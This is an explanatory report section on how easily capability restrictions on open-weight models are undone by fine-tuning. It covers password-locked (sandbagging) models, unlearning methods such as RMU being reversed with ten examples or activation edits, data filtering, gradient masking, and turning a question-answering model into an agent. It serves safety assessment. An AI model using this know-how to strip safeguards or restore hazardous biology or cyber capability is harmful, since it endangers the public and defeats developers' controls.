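One objection to these experiments is that the locks were created by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

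Felix Hofstätter and others also studied elicitation from password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), and later researchers have tried to build stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a password-locked model that was also trained with circuit breaking, which makes its internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports test models that better resist both prompting and further training. It also makes the fair criticism that, in earlier work, breaking a very weak lock reveals more about the lock than about the elicitation method. Success with a password-locked model is therefore good evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can restore hidden abilities, but if an evaluator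 fails to elicit an ability from another model, that model may still have it.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods generally use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants to remove, such as research on dangerous pathogens, and the retain set covers what the model should keep, such as general biology. The most direct method, gradient difference, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. It adjusts the weights to minimise

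−(error on the forget set) + (error on the retain set)

so the model gets worse at predicting the first and stays good at the second.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Training pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values when it processes text from the retain set. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever the subject is hazardous, and the model often produces gibberish.

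Developers commonly measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to such weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined a public 7-billion-parameter model to which RMU had been applied. RMU had lowered the model's score on the 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and its MMLU score by only one point.

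That score is consistent with a precise removal of hazardous knowledge, but a model that still held every fact and scrambled its activations whenever the subject came up would get the same score. RMU's training objective measures only the activations, so training can succeed without erasing any facts from the weights.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by corrupting the input or editing activations. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that such methods preserve general ability but may only suppress the model's outputs. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out as easily as filters.

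### Recovering knowledge with very little training

Łucki and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge without teaching it, by fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set. For comparison, they did the same to a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and to one they had only trained to refuse questions on the same topics.

| Treatment | WMDP biology, after treatment | After fine-tuning on ten examples | MMLU, after treatment |
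|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

*The untreated model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU. Figures from Łucki and colleagues.*

The model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, regained about 93% of its original margin over guessing, more than the refusal-trained model did, so on this measure RMU was easier to undo. NPO was harder to undo, but it lowered the MMLU score by six points. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples from the retain set fully restored the knowledge, whichever of the three methods had been used.

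A second experiment in the same study gives even clearer evidence of suppression. The researchers found the directions that RMU had introduced in the model's activations, much as others had done for refusal, and cancelled them while the model ran. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, slightly above its score before RMU. This procedure leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot have taught the model any biology.

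Łucki and colleagues also tried to read answers directly from the intermediate layers of the RMU model, but only 31.8% were right, so this method would not have revealed the hidden knowledge. A developer who reports that such a probe found nothing has therefore not shown that the model lacks the knowledge.

These results concern only a few methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, which had scored 70% on the biology questions. Unlearning lowered that score to between 24% and 32%. After the most effective tampering, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth, made with a method designed to resist tampering, reached only 36%, but it had lost so much general ability that it often struggled to write fluently.

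According to the main text, every fine-tuning run in the study used at most 16 updates to the weights and 128 examples, although the appendix lists some runs with up to 50 updates and 400 examples. Either way, the runs needed very little computing. Even with 64 examples of 512 tokens per update, the arithmetic for 16 updates would take about a minute on the accelerator assumed in the first section. A single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

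Some of these runs trained on the forget set itself, so it is less clear than in the ten-example experiment whether training elicited existing knowledge or taught it anew. However, one update seems unlikely to teach a model a large part of a specialist subject. The study's main limitation is that all the models derive from Llama 3 8B, and larger or differently trained models might behave differently.

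### Harmless text on a related subject

A modifier who doesn't have the forget set may still find ordinary writing about the same field. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether such writing is enough to undo the unlearning. They used public articles to generate paragraphs of general knowledge related to 15 of the WMDP questions, checked that the text did not directly answer any evaluation question, and fine-tuned unlearned models on it. To make the test harder, they removed the answer options from 70 questions and had another AI model rate the replies from 1 to 10.

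In one set of experiments, the original model's answers had an average rating of 5.92. Three unlearning methods reduced this to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on the harmless text brought it back to between 5.08 and 5.2. These models had been unlearned with LoRA, which Hu and colleagues found especially easy to reverse, but fine-tuning also reversed unlearning that changed all the weights, in one case raising the average from 1.27 to 6.2. The ratings measure how good and relevant an answer seems, so they are weaker evidence of correct knowledge than an expert's marking would be.

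Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment with lists of names that suggests why this works. They trained a model on lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. Next, they fine-tuned it on the lists cut off after "Anthony", leaving out the "Mark" that followed. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it again in every test after enough retraining. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one repetition it never did.

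Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the association between them intact, so restoring one also restored the other. Hazardous and harmless facts in biology may be associated in the same way. If so, a modifier could use the model's ordinary knowledge of the field to restore the part that the developer tried to remove.

In this toy setting, retraining on English text that ended in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, while retraining on unrelated gibberish recovered it in 9% of tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause of these failures. It also reports that researchers still find current unlearning techniques fragile, so the newer work has not fixed the methods that failed in 2024.

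RMU was the one partial exception. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but could not effectively get it to complete sentences with the missing knowledge. Their attack on RMU worked much better when they knew which layer the method had altered. Correct multiple-choice answers are a good sign that knowledge remains, but a person who wants instructions needs the model to write them. Evaluators should therefore also test written answers before judging how useful the recovered capability would be.

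### Facts that return without being taught

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that addresses the problem of accidental teaching by using facts that nobody can work out from one another. For example, someone who knows the dates of many historical events still cannot deduce whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

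The researchers made a model unlearn a set of such facts, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the retraining did not supply the tested facts, if the model could answer questions about them again, the information must have stayed in its weights, and the retraining had only made it accessible again.

The idea can also be stated mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer only if

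I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the unlearned weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from what they would have been if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For each method, they calculated a recovery rate: the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning damaged the model's other knowledge by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing counts towards both accuracies, but most of the information was clearly still in the model.

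In one test, researchers increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. So limiting the strength of unlearning to protect general ability does not fully explain why the methods failed.

The results were different for recently learned facts. The researchers invented names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. RMU still failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does, though this was only one dataset. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts because researchers can control them, but these tests may make a method look more reliable than it would be on the hazardous knowledge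 in a real model.

This test can prove that information remains, but failing to recover the information does not prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The facts must also be independent of each other, so the test does not suit skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Deeb and Roger add that a model may be safe in practice without complete removal if the information is hard enough to reach. However, the methods they tested did not make it hard to reach for someone who has the weights.

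### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A more promising approach is to discard the original weights and use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student which starts from random weights can acquire an unlearned model's permitted abilities without its hidden ones.

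They first tested the best possible result of unlearning. They trained one model on English and Korean text, and a second, which they call the oracle, on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, so that it behaved as though it had never seen Korean. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean at close to the oracle's slow pace. An equivalent arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same pattern.

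The two students behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the weights they started with. This helps explain why so many unlearning methods fail. They adjust a model until it gives the desired answers, but many sets of weights that give those answers still contain the old ability.

In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The student has little chance to copy the teacher's hidden ability because it doesn't show in the teacher's outputs. The students were much more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and in some cases were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data.

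Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + α × β × (random noise)

where β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. At α = 0 the old weights survive unchanged, while at α = 1 none of them remain. More damage makes the old ability harder to recover but requires more computing to repair.

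At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch with perfect data filtering, using 60 to 80% of the computing. It also required the developer to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means checking all of it. If the same proportion of computing held for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, UNDO would still take 300 to 400 years on the single accelerator assumed earlier, or about two weeks on ten thousand of them. However, many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them unlearning first could add only a modest amount of computing.

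There are reasons not to rely on the method yet. The detailed comparisons above used small models, with 100 million parameters in the language experiments, and skills that are easy to separate, though Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also improved robustness on WMDP, which is closer to the real problem. The result also depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was correspondingly less robust.

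Even if distillation produces a student model that lacks a capability, someone with the right training material can still teach it that capability. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can only make this harder. Distillation could still make it substantially harder, because ten harmless examples would no longer be enough to restore the capability. An assessor told that a capability has been removed should ask whether the developer edited the weights of a model that had it or trained new weights from scratch.

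## Judging a restriction made by leaving data out of training

Data filtering has withstood far more fine-tuning than refusal training or unlearning. In the most thorough public test, language models trained without text about hazardous biology still resisted after 10,000 updates to their weights, while the unlearned models in the previous section often failed within 16. Filtering doesn't always work this well. A genome model regained part of what its developers had withheld in under an hour on one accelerator, and a large coding model kept most of its hacking ability after its developer removed the cyber data from its training set. An assessor therefore has to work out which of these cases a filtered model resembles.

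### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Ten examples were enough to remove one model's refusals and to reverse another's unlearning. If each example were 500 tokens long, the ten would total 5,000 tokens. By the rule of thumb in the first section, memorising text takes about one bit per token, so a model could take in about 5,000 bits from them, roughly the storage needed for 600 letters. That is enough information to change when a model uses knowledge it already has, but far too little to teach it a branch of science.

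If the material was left out of a model's training data, the effort needed to restore the missing capability depends mainly on how much material there is and how hard it is to get. A cleverer fine-tuning method won't avoid that effort.

This argument assumes that the filter removed nearly all the material, that the model can't use the rest of its training data to work out what was removed, and that users won't give it the facts. Each assumption fails in some circumstances.

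### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which found the tenfold advantage mentioned in the first section. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, aiming to make them lack knowledge related to biological threats but be otherwise normal.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these words went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then filtered the remaining documents. Because the word search cleared more than 90% of the documents, the classifier needed only about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

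The researchers compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. In the main part of pretraining, both discarded every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text, the strong filter again discarded every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter kept those the classifier rated harmless and discarded 4.96%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on slightly more of the remaining text to make up the difference.

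The usual test of such a restriction is WMDP, the multiple-choice set also used in the unlearning studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. Some of the recovered scores in the previous section may therefore partly reflect good guessing, although the highest are well above 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also built a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model has to rate each answer without seeing the others.

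Before any tampering, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering was less effective on the multiple-choice version, where the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

### How the filtered models stood up to fine-tuning

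O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning each one on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the unwanted subjects, in four runs that included both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as the models with defences added after training. Those defences included circuit breaking, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then train against it.

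Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text showed an even clearer difference between the two approaches. It quickly undid circuit breaking, as harmless text had undone other unlearning methods, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects. This suggests an easy check for an assessor who doubts a developer's account of its filter. If a model's score on the withheld subject jumps after training on unrelated text, the model probably already had the knowledge. As with the tests of unlearning, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that the knowledge was absent.

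The computing for these attacks was inexpensive. They took about 17 hours on two accelerators, or $340 at the $10 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 updates can probably run several thousand more for little extra money. The experiment stopped at 10,000 updates, so it shows that restoring the knowledge takes more updates than that, but not how many more.

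They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Experts spent over $200,000 making the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of text, which deliberately avoid the most dangerous material. A dataset that included that material would probably be harder to assemble. This seems right for a lone amateur, but it is less reassuring about a state laboratory whose staff already have the documents. Nobody has measured how the quality of the data affects the result.

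The models and the test also limit what the experiment can show. Even the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, because the researchers stopped training it there to save computing power for other runs. None of the models had the post-training that makes a model a fluent assistant, and multiple-choice questions test recall rather than the ability to carry out a project.

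### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which they asked with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because their general training had taught them to find an answer in a passage and the filter had not removed that skill.

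Circuit breaking worked better here, as models protected this way often failed to answer correctly even when the text they were given contained the answer. Combining it with filtering made up for the weaknesses of each, but none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model, so a filtered model may add little. This argument is most convincing when one document contains the whole answer. If the user has to combine twenty papers that they can't follow, a model that explains technical text could be a real help even if it wasn't trained on any of them. An assessor should therefore test a filtered model both with and without documents and a search tool.

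### Filtering parts of documents

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, so it discarded an article's harmless paragraphs along with a single hazardous one. A less strict filter would have kept the whole article, including the hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026) avoid this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

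They tested two versions. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them, because training ignores its errors on them. In the second, which they call removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original. At the largest size, models trained either way scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

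The headline result, a 7,000-fold slowdown, means that the largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned during their original training. They don't measure the computing needed to teach it to them afterwards, which is much lower because a filtered model already knows English, chemistry and most of biology.

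Rathi and Radford separately measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune the models until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model unlearned with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, while the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much.

This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. One counts correct answers about specific facts, while the other measures how well a model predicts medical writing in general, which includes a lot of style and common vocabulary. A model might learn the style of medical prose well before it learns much medicine. Even so, the smaller figure is a reason not to treat "ten times more robust" as a constant.

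When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes harmful text the filter would otherwise miss but also discards a lot of harmless text. The model then performs somewhat worse on everything.

In this study, models trained with token removal and then taught to refuse medical questions refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. This counts against the objection that a filtered model may not know enough about a danger to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford suggest that telling familiar text from unfamiliar text is enough to learn which questions to refuse. The model trained on filtered documents learned this badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

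### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

All these methods depend on finding the unwanted material in a huge body of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one hazardous-biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* work catches 98% of hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The paper's alternative, selective gradient masking, was developed at Anthropic. It leaves the material in the training data and controls where the model stores it.

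The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as that subject changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject and leave its other knowledge intact.

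This method can remove most of what a model learns from hazardous text that nobody labelled, whereas an ordinary filter lets the model learn from all the text it misses. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of Spanish that the labels had missed. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many.

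Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, choosing biology as the subject to remove. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The table compares how much training it took to relearn the removed knowledge in this study and in Rathi and Radford's, with RMU as the common baseline.

| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Biology, 254 million parameters |
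|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 1 | 1 (13 million tokens) |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7 (85 to 92 million) |
| Ignoring errors on unwanted tokens | 3 | not tested |
| Replacing unwanted tokens | 13 | not tested |
| Selective gradient masking | not tested | 7 (92 million) |

*Text on the missing subject needed to predict it as well as an unfiltered model, relative to RMU. The first column comes from Rathi and Radford, the second from Shilov and colleagues.*

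Selective gradient masking was no harder to undo than the stricter document filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But masking let the model learn from those articles and keep more of its knowledge of related subjects.

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia collection, or about 137 million. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, around two thirds of the original amount, so relearning saved little data. But it would have taken very little computing. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of other text, for a total of 184 million tokens, and the formula from the first section gives about 12 minutes on one accelerator for a model this small.

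### A genome model that relearned quickly

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers had left a large class of virus sequences out of its training data as a precaution, and the model performed poorly on them.

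The researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the excluded class, then tested it on a closely related group they had held back. Within 50 updates, the model predicted the held-back sequences as well as it predicted harmless ones from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on one accelerator and cost about $7 at the assumed price. A modifier evidently doesn't need examples of everything the developer removed, because training on some of it can also improve predictions for close relatives.

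Fine-tuning was less effective when the group left out of training was more distantly related. In one case, 1,000 updates reduced a standard measure of the model's prediction error by about 20% but left it higher than for harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 updates brought no significant improvement. The 50-update figure is accurate but applies to the easiest version of the task.

A second test, closer to misuse than sequence prediction, measured how well the model could rank the effects of mutations. Its rankings were compared with laboratory measurements and scored from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). Fine-tuning for 28.9 accelerator-hours raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a comparable model whose developers had not filtered its data. In a summary for a Princeton University blog, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a score of around 0.2 far too low for reliable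 malicious use. The filter therefore did not keep the fine-tuned model much below the unfiltered one, though neither was very capable on this test.

Wei and colleagues also got similar performance without changing the weights. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the model's internal activations, and it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered model did. The blog post concludes that filtering had never really removed the dangerous knowledge. That may go too far, since the probe learned from 5,600 laboratory measurements of the effects it had to predict. Evo 2 may have supplied only a good general description of genetic sequences, with the rest coming from the measurements. This makes little practical difference to an assessor, because a modifier who has such measurements can use them too.

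### Why the results differ

Evo 2 and the *Deep Ignorance* models are almost the same size, and researchers fine-tuned each on material from the field left out of its training, so neither factor can explain the difference in outcome.

The most likely explanation is that the tests differed in how closely they resembled what the models had already learned. Evo 2 was trained on a very large number of other genomes, which share basic patterns with the excluded ones, and was then fine-tuned on close relatives of the test sequences. The *Deep Ignorance* tests mostly required particular facts from particular papers, and a model can't deduce one experimental result from another. Fine-tuning also became slow and uncertain in the more distant comparisons on Evo 2, which supports this explanation.

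The size of the gap in the training data matters more than the number of documents removed. If a developer removes a narrow topic but keeps the material around it, the model has most of what it needs to fill in the rest, and someone modifying the model can help by training it on related material. A wider gap is harder to fill but also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and many of the documents they discarded were probably harmless. OpenAI reduced the share of biology data for gpt-oss, yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

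The effect of model size is harder to judge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective in larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered ones. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their training compute. The researchers warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt, in which case filtering would become less effective as models grow. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and leading open-weight models now have a thousand times as many.

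Finally, the restriction may concern something other than facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. No single experiment has varied all these factors, so this reading of the evidence is reasonable but not yet established.

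A general skill such as programming is probably closer to the second case. A model learns it from millions of ordinary examples, and no filter can remove them all without ruining the product.

### Removing cyber data from a coding model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement learning environments where the model practised tasks, but kept its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyber attacks.

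Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled setting. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%. Moonshot also said that the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the improvement between generations more than made up for the missing data.

Someone looking for a vulnerability has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unusual input, write a short program to test an idea and fix that program when it fails. Software developers do all of this when they hunt for bugs. Specialist knowledge helps, but it isn't surprising that a model that is very good at these general skills can apparently manage most of Moonshot's test without the material the company removed.

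The small drop has other possible explanations. The filter may have missed a lot, since bug reports and security fixes are scattered through ordinary code. It may also have been applied only late in training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the company found the material in mid-training data, which is used towards the end of pretraining, and in the reinforcement-learning tasks. If the filter covered only those stages, the model could have learned a good deal about security before then. The two overall scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

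The scores are also hard to interpret because both are near the top of the scale. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The gap might be wider on harder tasks, but letting the model try again could narrow it. If two attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in 96% of cases. A model that fails a task once often fails it again, so the true figure would be lower.

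Outside evidence exists only for the earlier Kimi K3, which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 well below the leading closed models. K3 scored 32% on a public test of writing exploits. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. Moonshot used different tests, so its results can't be compared directly with these. If K3.1 Pro is better than K3 at this kind of work, though, it starts out able to complete a long attack occasionally,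 even with the filter.

Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures when The Indian Express reported them. The company plans to publish the weights by November 4, and outsiders can't fine-tune the model until then. The most useful experiment would train it on security material and record how much computing and data it needs to improve. A public test would be preferable for measuring this, because only Moonshot has its internal test and the unfiltered version of the model. Few groups have enough memory to fine-tune a model this large. Someone modifying the model would have at most a modest gap to close, and anyone satisfied with 81% could use it unmodified.

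## Judging a ban on tool use and autonomous action

A developer can stop a model from acting on its own by withholding the software it would need to act, or by keeping it from learning to use that software. Anyone who downloads the weights can supply the software. Training the model to use it costs more, but researchers have doubled an open-weight model's score on a standard test of software repair for roughly $9,000, and AI agents can now do some of this training themselves. However, all these experiments started with models that had probably already learned a good deal about programming, so they are weak evidence about a model whose developer had kept it from learning to act.

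### Two proposals for tools that are not agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces the most acute dangers of AI to a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed top human ability on all three, using caps on computing, licences and strict legal liability. A developer could escape the strictest liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. A passive system provides information and leaves any action to the user.

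Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI. Despite the name, the category includes agents that have a narrow job or guaranteed limits on what they can do. It also includes general, highly capable systems that only answer questions, and the restriction on these depends entirely on their staying passive.

He acknowledges in a footnote that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests either training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. If an oracle avoided such questions only because of its training, this would be a form of refusal, which fine-tuning removes easily. A limited ability to plan would be a missing skill, which should be harder to restore.

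Aguirre doesn't expect either measure to make open release safe. He tells regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and he favours strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may publish.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", a system designed not to be an agent. Its world model produces theories to explain a set of observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to return a probability, its training would not reward it for changing anything in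 the world, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next.

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. Without changing the model's weights, a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve a certain goal, have other software carry out the answers, and include the results in the next question. The growing record of results would serve as the agent's memory.

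Bengio and colleagues would guard against misuse with a second copy of their system, which would estimate the risk of harm from each question or answer and block it if the risk exceeded a set threshold. Anyone who held the weights could bypass this check, as with any external filter. The researchers don't claim the check would be enough, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

How much agentic skill a modifier could draw on depends on which version of the plan a developer follows. In the short-term version, Bengio and colleagues would build the checking system by fine-tuning an existing leading model, which would probably keep much of its agentic skill. In the long-term version, they would train the system from scratch.

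Bengio and colleagues worry mainly that an AI agent will pursue goals of its own. An agent made by putting a loop around a Scientist AI might be safer in that respect, since the user chooses its goal, but they warn that some of the danger could return once people ask the system for plans of action. A malicious user, however, wants an agent that reliably pursues the user's goal.

### Adding a scaffold and nothing else

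SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for programming, lets a model open files, edit them and run commands. It returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next one, until the model submits its work. Public scaffolds are free, so the user mainly pays to run the model for longer. These runs often fill 32,000 tokens or more, and doubling the length of text a model can handle nearly doubles the memory it needs.

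A scaffold can't improve the model's choices. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also has to write valid tool calls, the precisely formatted requests that the software carries out. A model that can't do this reliably won't work as a coding agent.

Tools don't always improve a model's performance. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave seven tests, mostly of programming and tool use, to GLM-4.5, an open-weight model designed for agentic work. It averaged 48.7% without a command-line toolkit and 42.1% with one. They report that the toolkit raised their own fine-tuned model's score by 7.2 points, but the average with tools includes a benchmark that the average without tools leaves out. On the same seven tests, the fine-tuned model also did worse with the toolkit, scoring 45.6% compared with 49.7% without it. An evaluator who gets a poor result with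 one scaffold should therefore try others before concluding that the model can't act autonomously.

If the model writes poor tool calls or loses track of what it is doing in every scaffold, someone has to train it.

### Training on recorded runs

One way to train an agent is to have a more skilled model carry out many tasks, record everything it does, and fine-tune the restricted model to produce the same steps. The recordings show how to format a tool call, when to look at a file, how to respond to an error and when to stop. Most of the cost comes from running the skilled model, checking its work and training on the long recordings.

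Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, used this method on Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 popular Python projects. A solution counts if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. With runs limited to about 32,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 24.4% to 49.5%.

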